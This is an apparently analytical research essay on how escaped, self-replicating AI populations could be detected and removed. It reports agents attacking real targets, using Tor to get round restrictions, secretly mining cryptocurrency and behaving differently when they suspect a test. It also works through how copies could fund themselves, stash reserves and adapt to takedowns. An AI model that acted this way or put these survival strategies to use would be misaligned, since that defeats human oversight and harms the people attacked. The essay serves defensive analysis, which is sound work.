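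XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test. If it suspects one in a share *a* of runs and attacks in a share *r* of all runs, its attack rate when it suspects nothing is

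r / (1 − a).

If all of Mythos 5's attacks came in runs where it didn't suspect a test, its attack rate in those runs is 0.60 / 0.98, or about 61%, so awareness makes almost no difference. On the same assumption, a model that attacked in 1% of runs but suspected a test in 90% of them would have a rate of 10% in the runs where it didn't suspect one.

Even a score of zero may be weak evidence that a model won't attack. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs. If all of those runs were informative, its true rate is probably below 1%. If it suspected a test in 90% of them, only 30 would be informative, and a model that attacks 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of making no attack in 30 runs. The 90% is an assumption, but it illustrates why AISI was reluctant to credit the training for the result.

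Two studies offer some direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

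But a model that believes it is being tested isn't always more careful. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This fits the AISI incident, where Mythos 5 thought it was in a hacking exercise and treated a stranger as part of it. A model may behave better if it suspects an alignment test but be more willing to attack if it suspects a hacking test.

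Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, makes it more plausible that escaped copies would behave like a criminal operator, but it also makes that prediction harder to test. A copy that can spot a staged environment has some of the skill it would need to spot a decoy or a sinkhole, and its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it would behave after an escape. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one remedy, which is to test a new model on real conversations that users had with an earlier one. However, nobody has a comparable collection of real takedowns of AI copies to replay.

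Another proposal is to teach models less about oversight. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests removing details of particular tests and monitoring systems from training data, though so far the case rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering training data would do less to hide police methods, because takedowns like Emotet's are covered in the news and a copy with web access could look them up.

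### A detailed but false picture

Mythos 5 had an elaborate theory of the people it was dealing with, including how often they checked the project, why they advertised their use of AI tools, and what the test's designers wanted. The theory was wrong about the most important point, and it also seems to have been wrong about who could stop the agent. Mythos 5 used the Tor anonymity network to get around restrictions at GitHub, and that traffic alerted AISI's security staff, who shut down all the runs within an hour.

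People can also give an agent false information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems.

If an escaped copy were convinced that it was in a hacking exercise and that the police were characters in it, it would look like a criminal operator in any one encounter, deceiving people, reacting to setbacks and trying again. Over a longer period, it would make strange mistakes. It might assume that the exercise's designers had left it a way to win, and follow an opening that was really a trap. It would have little reason to save money or stay silent for ten months, because it would expect the exercise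 to end. Defenders who understood what it believed could predict its behavior better than they could predict that of Emotet's gang.

It could also be more dangerous than an agent that understood its situation, because it would have no reason to avoid harming people it believed weren't real. Monitors that read a model's reasoning might not flag it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

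An operator can be wrong about some things and still adapt. Emotet's gang evidently didn't foresee the raid, but it changed what it did afterwards. When the evidence changed, Mythos 5 revised its answers but not its conduct. In that respect it was closer to WannaCry than its inventive tactics suggest.

Knowing about its pursuers helps a copy when the right response depends on who they are. If a hosting company has closed its account over an unpaid bill, the copy can open another one there, but if police are watching that company, it should stay away.

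AISI's method could test, with few resources, whether copies know who is pursuing them and act on that knowledge. Researchers could take an agent's summary from the middle of a long simulated task and add evidence of a search, by the hosting company in some runs and by police in others. They would ask some copies who was looking for them and let the others carry on. If the copies that were asked named the right pursuer, but the others responded the same way to both, the copies would have the knowledge without using it.

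## Compute and money: what an escaped population would live on

An escaped copy needs a processor to act, even if it knows who is pursuing it. If it loses its hardware, it stops running until another machine restarts it, so where it gets hardware affects both how well it can plan and how defenders can stop it.

### Three sources of computing power

Escaped copies could run on the processors of hijacked machines, as the Toronto worm did. They could rent machines with money they had earned or stolen. Or they could use someone else's account with an AI company or a cloud host and leave that person to pay.

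| Source | What the copies gain | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked machines | No bills, and no supplier that can evict every copy at once | Each machine's owner, its internet provider, or whoever closes the flaw |
| Rented machines | Fast chips, larger models, and the option of moving elsewhere | The host, the payment firm, or anyone who seizes the money |
| Someone else's account | The best closed models, with no hardware to look after | The account's owner, or the company that provides the service |

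A population could combine these sources. For example, a household device that is too slow to run a useful model can still relay messages to hide the location of a rented server that runs one.

### A model spread over fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a study that appeared on 12 October 2026, they asked whether a self-replicating model could run without data-centre chips. To test this on cheap hardware, they bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, so they split the model across the boxes. A language model calculates in successive layers, and each box handled two layers before passing its result to the next box, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*,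 a Chinese news article about the study.

The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand English words an hour. The researchers divided the model and installed the pieces themselves, so the experiment showed only that the hardware can run such a model.

A model small enough to run on one computer would not need to be split, but it would be much weaker. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was a one-evening trial of a model not presented as an agent, but a worm that understood its surroundings so poorly would not spread far.

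At the other extreme, hobbyists can now run enormous models at home. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) reports that one hobbyist ran Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, at 3.11 tokens a second on a single machine with two gaming graphics cards. The model is about a hundred times the size of the one on the television boxes, and it ran eight times as fast. This weakens the argument that small models must have the advantage on hijacked hardware. But few people own such a machine, and someone who has built one will probably notice when it is busy.

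### Setting up on unfamiliar hardware

The Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman next tested whether a small model could do the installation. Setting up a language model on a new computer often runs into missing packages and mismatched drivers. A conventional worm can handle these problems only if its programmer has prepared for each type of machine. The researchers gave the job to Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and it got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a small Nvidia board for hobbyists. Qwen installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, not a copy of itself.

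Qwen succeeded more often when it had notes from earlier attempts. When one instance failed or got stuck, the harness started another and gave it the error messages, debugging notes and strategies of its predecessors. The success rate rose from 45% in the first of six generations to between 61% and 84% in later ones, 华尔街见闻 reports. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, going from 45% to 84% cuts the average number of attempts per installation from 2.2 to 1.2 and nearly halves the time.

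The researchers also let Qwen ask Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, for advice. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that this produced no measurable improvement. According to 华尔街见闻, the small model was too confused to know what to ask. If so, a population of weak copies might gain less from a few clever ones than from a shared file of notes. But the notes helped with a task where success is easy to check, because an installed model either answers requests or doesn't. A copy that writes down how it evaded the police can't check in a similar way whether its method worked.

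### Spreading across eight simulated devices

To test the full cycle of replication, Zhou and Freeman built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The agent directing the worm had to find another machine, gain access, install a working model there and launch the next generation. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. No other open-weight model tested completed the cycle.

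The researchers had made this much easier than a real attack. They left a debugging port open on every device, with no login, so the worm didn't have to break in. For that reason, they call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. It again left the much smaller Llama model on each device.

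The separate server matters most for removal. The worm had spread to eight machines, but it still relied on one model on that server for its decisions. Switching the server off would have stopped the spread at once, leaving eight devices running a model that could not continue it. The worm was therefore closer to a botnet with a command server than to a population with no centre.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, criticized the study on these grounds and others. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports his objections that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline."

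He is right that no model in the study replicated itself onto the cheap devices, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection about the open port is weaker. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android television boxes, so criminals evidently have little trouble getting into them. It is much less certain that a model small enough to run on such a box could direct the spreading.

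Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to manage it soon. They plotted open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found a gain of about 13.7 points a year. If that continues, a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The data lie close to a straight line, but Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) rightly objects that the index measures general ability, not success at attacking devices. Two models with the same score could differ a good deal in how long they can work without a serious mistake, and replication depends on that more than most tasks do.

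### What two million boxes would amount to

Suppose that a self-replicating model took over as many devices as Kimwolf did, all of them like the boxes in the experiment. At 15 boxes to a copy, two million would hold

2,000,000 / 15 ≈ 133,000 copies,

and at 0.39 tokens a second each, their total output would be

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second.

华尔街见闻 reports 80,000 tokens a second, which it equates to the output of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, but it doesn't explain how it got these figures. Both are too high for the measured speed. To reach 80,000, each copy would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second, or the boxes would have to hold about 205,000 copies, with fewer than ten boxes per copy. If 40 chips produce 80,000 tokens a second, each produces 2,000, and at that rate the copies' measured output equals that of only 26 chips. The estimate may assume a better-tuned system than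 the one the researchers ran.

Either number is tiny for a population of that size. On the reported figures, one H100 does the work of 50,000 boxes, so 40 could replace all two million. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 40 of them cost $80 an hour, or about $700,000 a year. A criminal who hijacked the boxes for their computing power would have gone to extraordinary trouble to save that amount.

The population would also take a long time to reach that size. Red Code estimates that preparing a new device takes 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model and 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter one. At 0.39 tokens a second, the larger model's times correspond to between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens of work. Growing from one copy to 133,000 requires about 17 doublings. These would take between 50 and 106 days if every copy made another in 71 to 150 hours, never failed and never had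 to search for a victim. Growth would be slower still if each of the 15 boxes needed its own lengthy set-up.

### Thinking slowly while someone cleans up

A copy running on television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second would need three and a half hours to reason for 5,000 tokens before choosing its next step, and a month to write a million tokens. The AI Security Institute's staff shut down all their runs within an hour of the alert about Mythos 5. In an hour, the copy would have written about two pages.

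Having 133,000 copies doesn't make any one of them faster. They could examine many potential victims at the same time, since each search is independent, but they could not decide any sooner what to do about a raid. Anything they did in the first hours would have to follow scripts they had written beforehand, such as a rule to move when a neighbouring device stops responding. Defenders would face fixed responses, much as they do with an ordinary worm.

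A copy's slowness matters less over a long campaign. Air and colleagues cited ten days as the median time for a company to detect an intrusion, and in that time a copy could write 337,000 tokens, enough to install itself two or three times. The PlugX clean-up lasted 16 months from the day Sekoia took over the address. A copy too slow to win any quick exchange could still check which of its neighbours had disappeared and rewrite its scripts before the next stage of a police operation. A fast raid that reaches most of the devices at once would therefore work better against this population than a gradual one, which would give the copies time to adapt.

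Splitting a model between boxes also makes each copy fragile. 华尔街见闻 writes that unplugging any one box would leave the network undisturbed. That is true of the network as a whole, but the copy that used the box has lost two layers of its model and can't produce another token. If defenders clean a tenth of the boxes at random, the share of copies with all 15 still working is

0.9^15 ≈ 21%.

The other 79% of copies stop until something replaces their missing pieces. Enough devices would remain to rebuild most of them, and software that splits a model across devices can route around a missing one if another holds the same layers. But ordinary programs would have to do the repair, since a broken copy can't reason about how to fix itself.

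The experiment put all 15 boxes on one local network. Few homes have that many television boxes, so copies in the wild would have to pass their calculations between homes. This would slow them only modestly. If each of the 15 connections added a twentieth of a second, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6. Detection would be a bigger problem for the copies. Internet providers could see large model files, and then a steady exchange of data, passing between devices that don't normally communicate. As Stanciuc notes, providers could quarantine the infected customers. They could do this, and governments could ban weak factory passwords as Britain has, without having to outwit the copies.

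### What money would buy

A copy on a rented data-centre chip could respond to a setback within seconds, run a larger model than the television boxes could hold, and keep spare accounts with several hosts so that it could carry on if one evicted it. Money would do more than anything else within an escaped population's reach to make it behave like a criminal operator.

Escaped copies would compete with legitimate firms for chips, and those firms will pay more as better models let them earn more from each chip. An escaped copy's profit margin could be narrow. Suppose a copy rents a chip at $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and wins one $100 job a day. If clients accept 41% of its work, it takes in an average of $41 a day and makes a profit of $5. If a payment firm then freezes half its income, the copy loses more than $15 a day and soon can no longer pay for the chip.

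### Doing the work is the easy part

The 41% in that example is a real score on the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The benchmark gives agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

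This is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, and it removes much of the old reason to think agents could not support themselves by honest work. The result applies less directly to escaped copies. Fable 5.2 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so to get the same earning power, an escaped copy would have to steal the weights or buy access from a company that can read its requests. The index also gives agents projects with clear descriptions. They don't have to find clients, compete with other bidders or collect fees, and they can't lose future jobs because of a bad review.

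Agents have done some of these other tasks in tests of running a business, mostly in 2025. In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with more money on average than the one person who tried it, but every model had runs that collapsed. In one, the agent wrongly believed it had closed the business and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An escaped copy that mistook routine charges for an attack would waste its savings fleeing a threat that didn't exist.

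The same year, in Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude run a small automated shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold goods for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Later models would surely do better, since they keep track of long tasks far more reliably. But these customers were only teasing, whereas an escaped copy would deal with people who cheat others for a living, and it could not take them to court.

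Identity checks are a separate obstacle. In early 2025, the models that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested in RepliBench completely failed a simulated check, but image generators have improved since. A copy can also avoid the check by paying someone to open the account. It then depends on a person who can take the money or be arrested, and who may willingly talk to the police.

METR's estimate that fraud could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year is mostly about the first step, persuading a victim to pay. After that, the bank can reverse the transfer and the police can trace it. Cryptocurrency avoids banks, which makes theft from automated contracts on a blockchain an obvious alternative. In December 2025, Anthropic reported a simulation in which agents examined 2,849 recently launched contracts and found two previously unknown flaws worth $3,694 in total. The search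 with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. That is a small return, but the thief needs no client or passport, and a better or cheaper model would raise the margin, both for the thief and for everyone else looking for the same flaws.

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* suggested that most self-replicating agents might live by selling services that people are happy to buy, since theft, fraud and blackmail make up a small part of the economy. Competition from legitimate firms would reduce their profits, as sceptics of METR's model argue, but might not eliminate them. Such a population would be easier to find than a gang because it has to advertise, but it might be harder to remove because its customers would object.

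### Cases of agents obtaining money or hardware

In none of the known cases has an AI agent come close to supporting itself. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had been posting on social media. The gift shows that an AI system can attract money without working for it. But the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money and could have switched the chatbot off and kept the wallet.

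*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes an agent that used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency during its training and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. Nobody had asked it to do either, and firewall alerts led to its discovery. Mining requires no client or identity check, so it is the simplest way to turn stolen computing power into money that can pay for rented machines. In this case, however, the company owned the chips and could stop the mining as soon as it found out.

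The July agents got the use of Hugging Face's servers, but they still depended on OpenAI, which paid for every token they produced.

A copy that uses someone else's account has an identity that has already passed every check, but it has to keep its use low enough that the owner overlooks the bill. The AI company can also cut off many copies at once if it can tell which requests come from them, which no one could do to a population spread across television boxes.

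### Where to keep the savings

To survive a takedown as Emotet's gang did, copies would need reserves, but they would not have to keep running. A weights file can sit in storage until a scheduled task loads and runs it months later, provided someone pays the storage bill. A worm can also lie dormant, but when it reactivates it has only the machines it had already infected, while a copy with money can rent new ones that the police have never seen.

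The copies need money they can access. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. If a thousand copies share the key to a single wallet of $50,000, investigators who capture one copy may be able to empty it. If each copy holds its own $50 instead, the others lose nothing when one is captured, but none of them can afford a new server for more than a day or two. A wallet can also require several keys at once, so that capturing one copy is not enough to empty it. But after a raid, the copies would have to find one another before they could spend anything, at the point when defenders had done the most to keep them apart.

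## Four kinds of escaped population and how each would respond to removal

The five features could combine in many ways, but four combinations cover most of the populations that researchers have described:

- small models on hijacked household devices
- agents that copy only their instructions, while a commercial service runs the model
- open-weight agents that criminals launch and steer
- a frontier model that runs on its own stolen weights

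Nobody has had to remove any of these populations, so we can only infer how each would respond. A dagger (†) marks the ratings below that have better support because they rest on an experiment or a recorded incident, though none of those experiments or incidents involved an escaped population.

| Feature | Small models on hijacked devices | Agents that copy only their instructions | Criminals' open-weight agents | Frontier model with stolen weights |
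|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low to moderate† | High while a provider serves them | Moderate to high† | High† |
| Coordination | Low | Moderate | High, because the criminals organise them | High† |
| Stable goals | Little beyond copying | Weak, because the text files change | As stable as the criminals' own | Unknown over months |
| Situational awareness | Low | Moderate | High, because the criminals follow the news | High but unreliable† |
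| Compute and money | Many weak processors†, no money | Little needed at first | Whatever the criminals can buy or steal | Very large needs, no proven income |

### Small models on hijacked devices

Experiments have tested parts of this case. The Toronto worm spread through a test network using a modest open-weight model, and the television boxes showed that very cheap hardware can hold a model. No small model has yet completed the whole cycle on such hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, the Anthropic researchers use the name "digital slime mold" for the form it might take.

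Patching would slow these copies but probably not stop them. They could try a different flaw on the next machine, and many cheap devices never get security updates from their makers. Owners would have to replace those devices, or internet providers would have to isolate them. Defenders would have no accounts to close. However, Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them. The site's operators could then block the download or record which machines request it.

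Cutting communications would stop the spread. A copy that fits on one machine would keep running, while one split across fifteen machines would stop. Police could not collect millions of machines from people's homes, but if the worm relied on a central server for its decisions, as in the Anthropic test, seizing that server would stop it spreading. Arresting whoever released the worm would not remove any copies.

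### Agents that copy only their instructions

The first difficulty in removing the kind of agent that *Personality Self-Replicators* describes would be noticing it, because it would look like any other web application that calls a language model. Some hosts also offer free servers that are good enough to run it. The post suggests that hosts watch for servers that call AI companies' models very often, but this would also flag many legitimate businesses.

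Closing accounts would be the strongest measure. In March 2026, the post's author argued in the comments that open-weight models were still too poor at long tasks to replace commercial ones, which gave a few companies great power over these agents. Open-weight models have improved since then.

An agent that one company cuts off might move to another company's model with its character largely intact. *Persona Self-Replication Experiment* (2026) trained a version of GPT-4o to support a persona from online communities, then had the persona direct its own copying onto the ordinary GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The original had trouble telling the copy from itself. This is some evidence that a persona can survive a change of model, but its skills would depend on the new model.

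Freezing the agents' funds might achieve little. A commenter on the post wrote that an agent with one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, could start a single copy with enough money for about 500 million tokens, or a hundred copies with enough for about 5 million each. If someone emptied one of the hundred wallets, the other 99 copies would keep running. The commenter therefore expected large numbers of cheap, short-lived copies, and police who went after their wallets one at a time would struggle to keep up.

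The remaining measures would also be fairly weak. These agents rent their servers or use free ones, so patching other people's machines would hardly affect them. An agent that lost its connection to the AI company could do nothing, but its files would survive, and it could start again from them later. Seizing a server would remove only one set of files, and the files are small enough to keep almost anywhere. Arrests might remove human helpers, and the post mentions one project that aims to create self-replicating agents and release them on purpose. But agents already released would keep running until someone cut them off.

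### Open-weight agents that criminals launch and steer

Evidence that criminals could run such agents is growing quickly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, can build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The paper was published through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

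In a number of cases, attackers have already switched to an open model after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

Older gangs such as Emotet's are the best guide to how these criminals would respond to removal. If defenders patched one flaw, the gang would set its agents to find another. No company could switch off the model. Companies could close only the gang's server rental and payment accounts, and the gang could open new ones under other names. Copies that lost contact with the gang would follow their last orders until it restored a channel. The gang would lose time and money if its servers were seized.

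Arrests would matter more here than in the other three cases, because the gang decides what the population is for. Arrests might also give police passwords or a stop command, but they would not by themselves stop agents that were already running. Machines infected with PlugX did little once the malware's operators had gone, whereas agents with orders to earn money and replace lost copies might continue to do both. Police would therefore be wise to take control of the command channel before they arrest anyone.

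### A frontier model running its own stolen weights

The high ratings in the table come from models running on their developers' systems. No closed model is known to have copied its own weights out, and the Claude models in Palisade's tests installed Qwen rather than their own weights. Watkins, the consultant quoted by Live Science, thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself for now because of the resources it would need.

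Patching would probably be less effective against this population than against any other that breaks into machines. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An escaped model of similar ability could presumably find many vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed yet.

Its main weakness would be hardware. A very large model would need twenty servers with eight H100 chips each, by the rough estimate from the 2024 debate. At $2 an hour per chip, those 160 chips would cost $320 an hour, or about $2.8 million a year. Many copies could run on them at once, but all of those copies would stop if the host closed the account or police seized the servers. A capable population could prepare by renting from several hosts and storing spare copies of the weights elsewhere.

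If defenders cut off communications, each group of servers could still reason and plan but could not earn money or warn the others. The only people to arrest would be any who had stolen the weights or helped the copies. This population would respond most like a criminal operator, but it might depend on only a few sites.

### Why adapting matters more than speed

Suppose that copies multiply at a rate *g* and defenders remove them at a rate *d*. After *t* days, the size of the population is

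N(t) = N(0) × e^((g − d)t).

Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double in a matter of days. If it would double every five days without any removals, *g* is 0.139 a day. I use 0.20 a day for *d*, which means that defenders remove about 18% of the copies each day. Nobody has measured a real removal rate, so this value is only an illustration. At these rates, a population of 100,000 copies falls to about 15,900 in 30 days and to about one copy by day 188.

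Now suppose that on day 30 the copies find a way around the countermeasure, and *d* drops to 0.10. The population starts growing and returns to 100,000 around day 78.

A population that grows somewhat faster but cannot adapt does worse. If it doubles every four days instead of five, it still shrinks, to about one copy by day 431. It would have to double in less than three and a half days to outgrow a removal rate of 0.20.

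In the formula, raising *g* has the same effect as lowering *d* by the same amount. But adapting matters more than copying faster, for reasons the formula leaves out. Fast copying makes a population easier to detect, and slow hardware limits how fast it can copy. Defenders can also offset a worm's faster copying by removing copies faster, but a population that adapts can undo that improvement and later ones.

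Defenders can adapt as well. Suppose every countermeasure works for 30 days and then fails. The population shrinks over the long run if defenders always have the next one ready within 47 days, and grows if they take 48 days or more. If they take 20 days each time, the population falls to about one copy after 16 months.

The recovery by day 78 also assumes coordination, with all 15,900 survivors adopting the new method at once. If instead one copy discovers the method and only its descendants use it, they would not number 100,000 on average until about day 328. If copies multiply and disappear at random, this line also has a 72% chance (0.10/0.139) of eventually dying out.

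A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* warned against partial countermeasures, comparing them to the misuse of antibiotics. If a countermeasure removes most of the agents but spares the resistant ones, the survivors can take over the space the others leave. The commenter would use a measure only if it was reasonably certain to eliminate every agent of the kind it targeted.

That advice is too strict for a fast-growing population. If defenders did nothing for 30 days, 100,000 copies that doubled every five days would become 6.4 million. The advice makes more sense for a measure that works only once, such as exploiting a flaw in the agents' harness that its developers will soon patch.

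### Which features can replace one another

Escaped copies can either rent machines or break into them, so money and hacking skill can largely replace each other. This is relevant to a dispute that Sabin reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might build a lasting botnet that controlled the whole internet.

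Several security experts told Sabin that this was far-fetched or nearly impossible. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that such a swarm would always have "a clear leash", because commercial providers can cut it off and attackers who use open models have to pay for computing power. Another expert in the same article said that a swarm could be dangerous without being perfect. Lee's argument is a good reason to doubt that a swarm could take over the whole internet. But the Toronto worm could usually set up its own model on captured machines, so some attackers could make their victims pay for the computing power.

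Simple software can make up for some missing capability. A rule in the harness made the Toronto worm abandon hopeless attacks, and notes from earlier attempts helped a small model install software. Selection can partly replace situational awareness, since copies that happen to resist a countermeasure survive it without knowing it exists. But this is slow and wasteful, as in the example of the lone copy, and the population may die out before a resistant copy appears.

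Some features are of little use without others. A copy that knows the police are close still needs somewhere to go, and savings won't help a copy that takes a police operation for a network fault. For a population to adapt, one copy has to recognise the countermeasure, and the others have to learn of it and act on it. Agents have failed to recognise a countermeasure, as when some of the July agents mistook their lockout for a technical fault. They have also failed to act on information, as when Mythos 5 kept attacking a target it had been told was real.

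Stable goals matter most when the population also has reserves. A plan to rebuild in ten months requires copies that still have that goal and money for new servers. A copy that survives by moving from one hijacked machine to the next would gain little from such a plan.

A human operator can supply most of what a population lacks, including goals, money and an understanding of the police. Copies on television boxes might need hours to think about a takedown, while a criminal could read about it in the news and respond in minutes. If the criminal could send new instructions to all the boxes, a population that had behaved like a worm would start to behave like Emotet. It would also acquire Emotet's weaknesses, because defenders would have a channel to seize and someone to arrest. The criminal could not make the boxes faster, so each copy would still be slow to handle problems that the instructions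 didn't cover.

Removal can turn one kind of population into another, which defenders would need a different plan to handle. If AI companies cut off agents that had copied only their instructions, the survivors might switch to open-weight models and start looking for hardware. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that the distinction between these agents and escaped models will fade as models improve. Arresting a gang could also leave its agents running without anyone in charge.

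### RAND's assessment of last-resort measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considered a much more extreme emergency, in which an AI system was spreading around the world, threatened humanity and could survive without people to maintain it. He looked for technical measures with global reach that the United States could take quickly and alone. He therefore left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

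The most destructive option was to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with the electromagnetic pulse. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless metal building can reduce the pulse tenfold, which might protect many data centres, but the damage to power grids could be severe. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack. Vermeer concluded that this may not be viable.

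Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet, and discussed three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing:** the government would need control of nearly all the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and many of them are outside the United States.
- **Domain names:** twelve organisations run the central servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail about a day after a shutdown, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
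- **Physical connections:** disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Many other connections would remain.

An internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal offline. Agents that relied on a commercial provider would stop working while they were cut off, but a model on its own servers would keep running.

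A shutdown could even make the population shrink more slowly. In the earlier example, a population with a growth rate of 0.139 and a removal rate of 0.20 halves about every 11 days. Suppose a shutdown stopped all growth but also cut the removal rate to 0.05, because defenders could no longer clean machines remotely. The population would then take 14 days to halve. Everyone else would also lose internet access.

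Vermeer thought specialised AI tools were relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. He described two types. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to fight for each machine. But restrictions that keep the hunter/killer under human control might also make it too weak to win.

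AI agents already have some of the skills this would take. SecurityWeek reports that in Anthropic's experiment with three competing agents, the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. But the experiment involved only three machines, and nobody had asked the agents to stay within the law. A government tool that deleted files from private computers would raise the same legal questions as the PlugX operation, for which the FBI obtained warrants.

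Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to stop a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, and recommended prevention, planning with other countries and more research. But the AI he imagined was far more dangerous than a worm on television boxes, which internet providers and device owners could fight without these measures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, covers the planning.

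Governments might also lose time working out what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week passed in the game before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and nobody knew the agents' motives. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. In a week, an unopposed population that doubled every five days would grow 2.6-fold.

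Investigators who captured a copy could narrow down which kind of population it came from by finding out where its model was running. If the copy was sending requests to an AI company, that company could look for others like it and cut them off. If it was using an open-weight model on a rented server, the payments for the server might lead to a gang. If the model was on a hijacked household device, internet providers could look for similar traffic from other homes. And if the weights matched no published model, investigators could ask the leading developers whether the weights were theirs.
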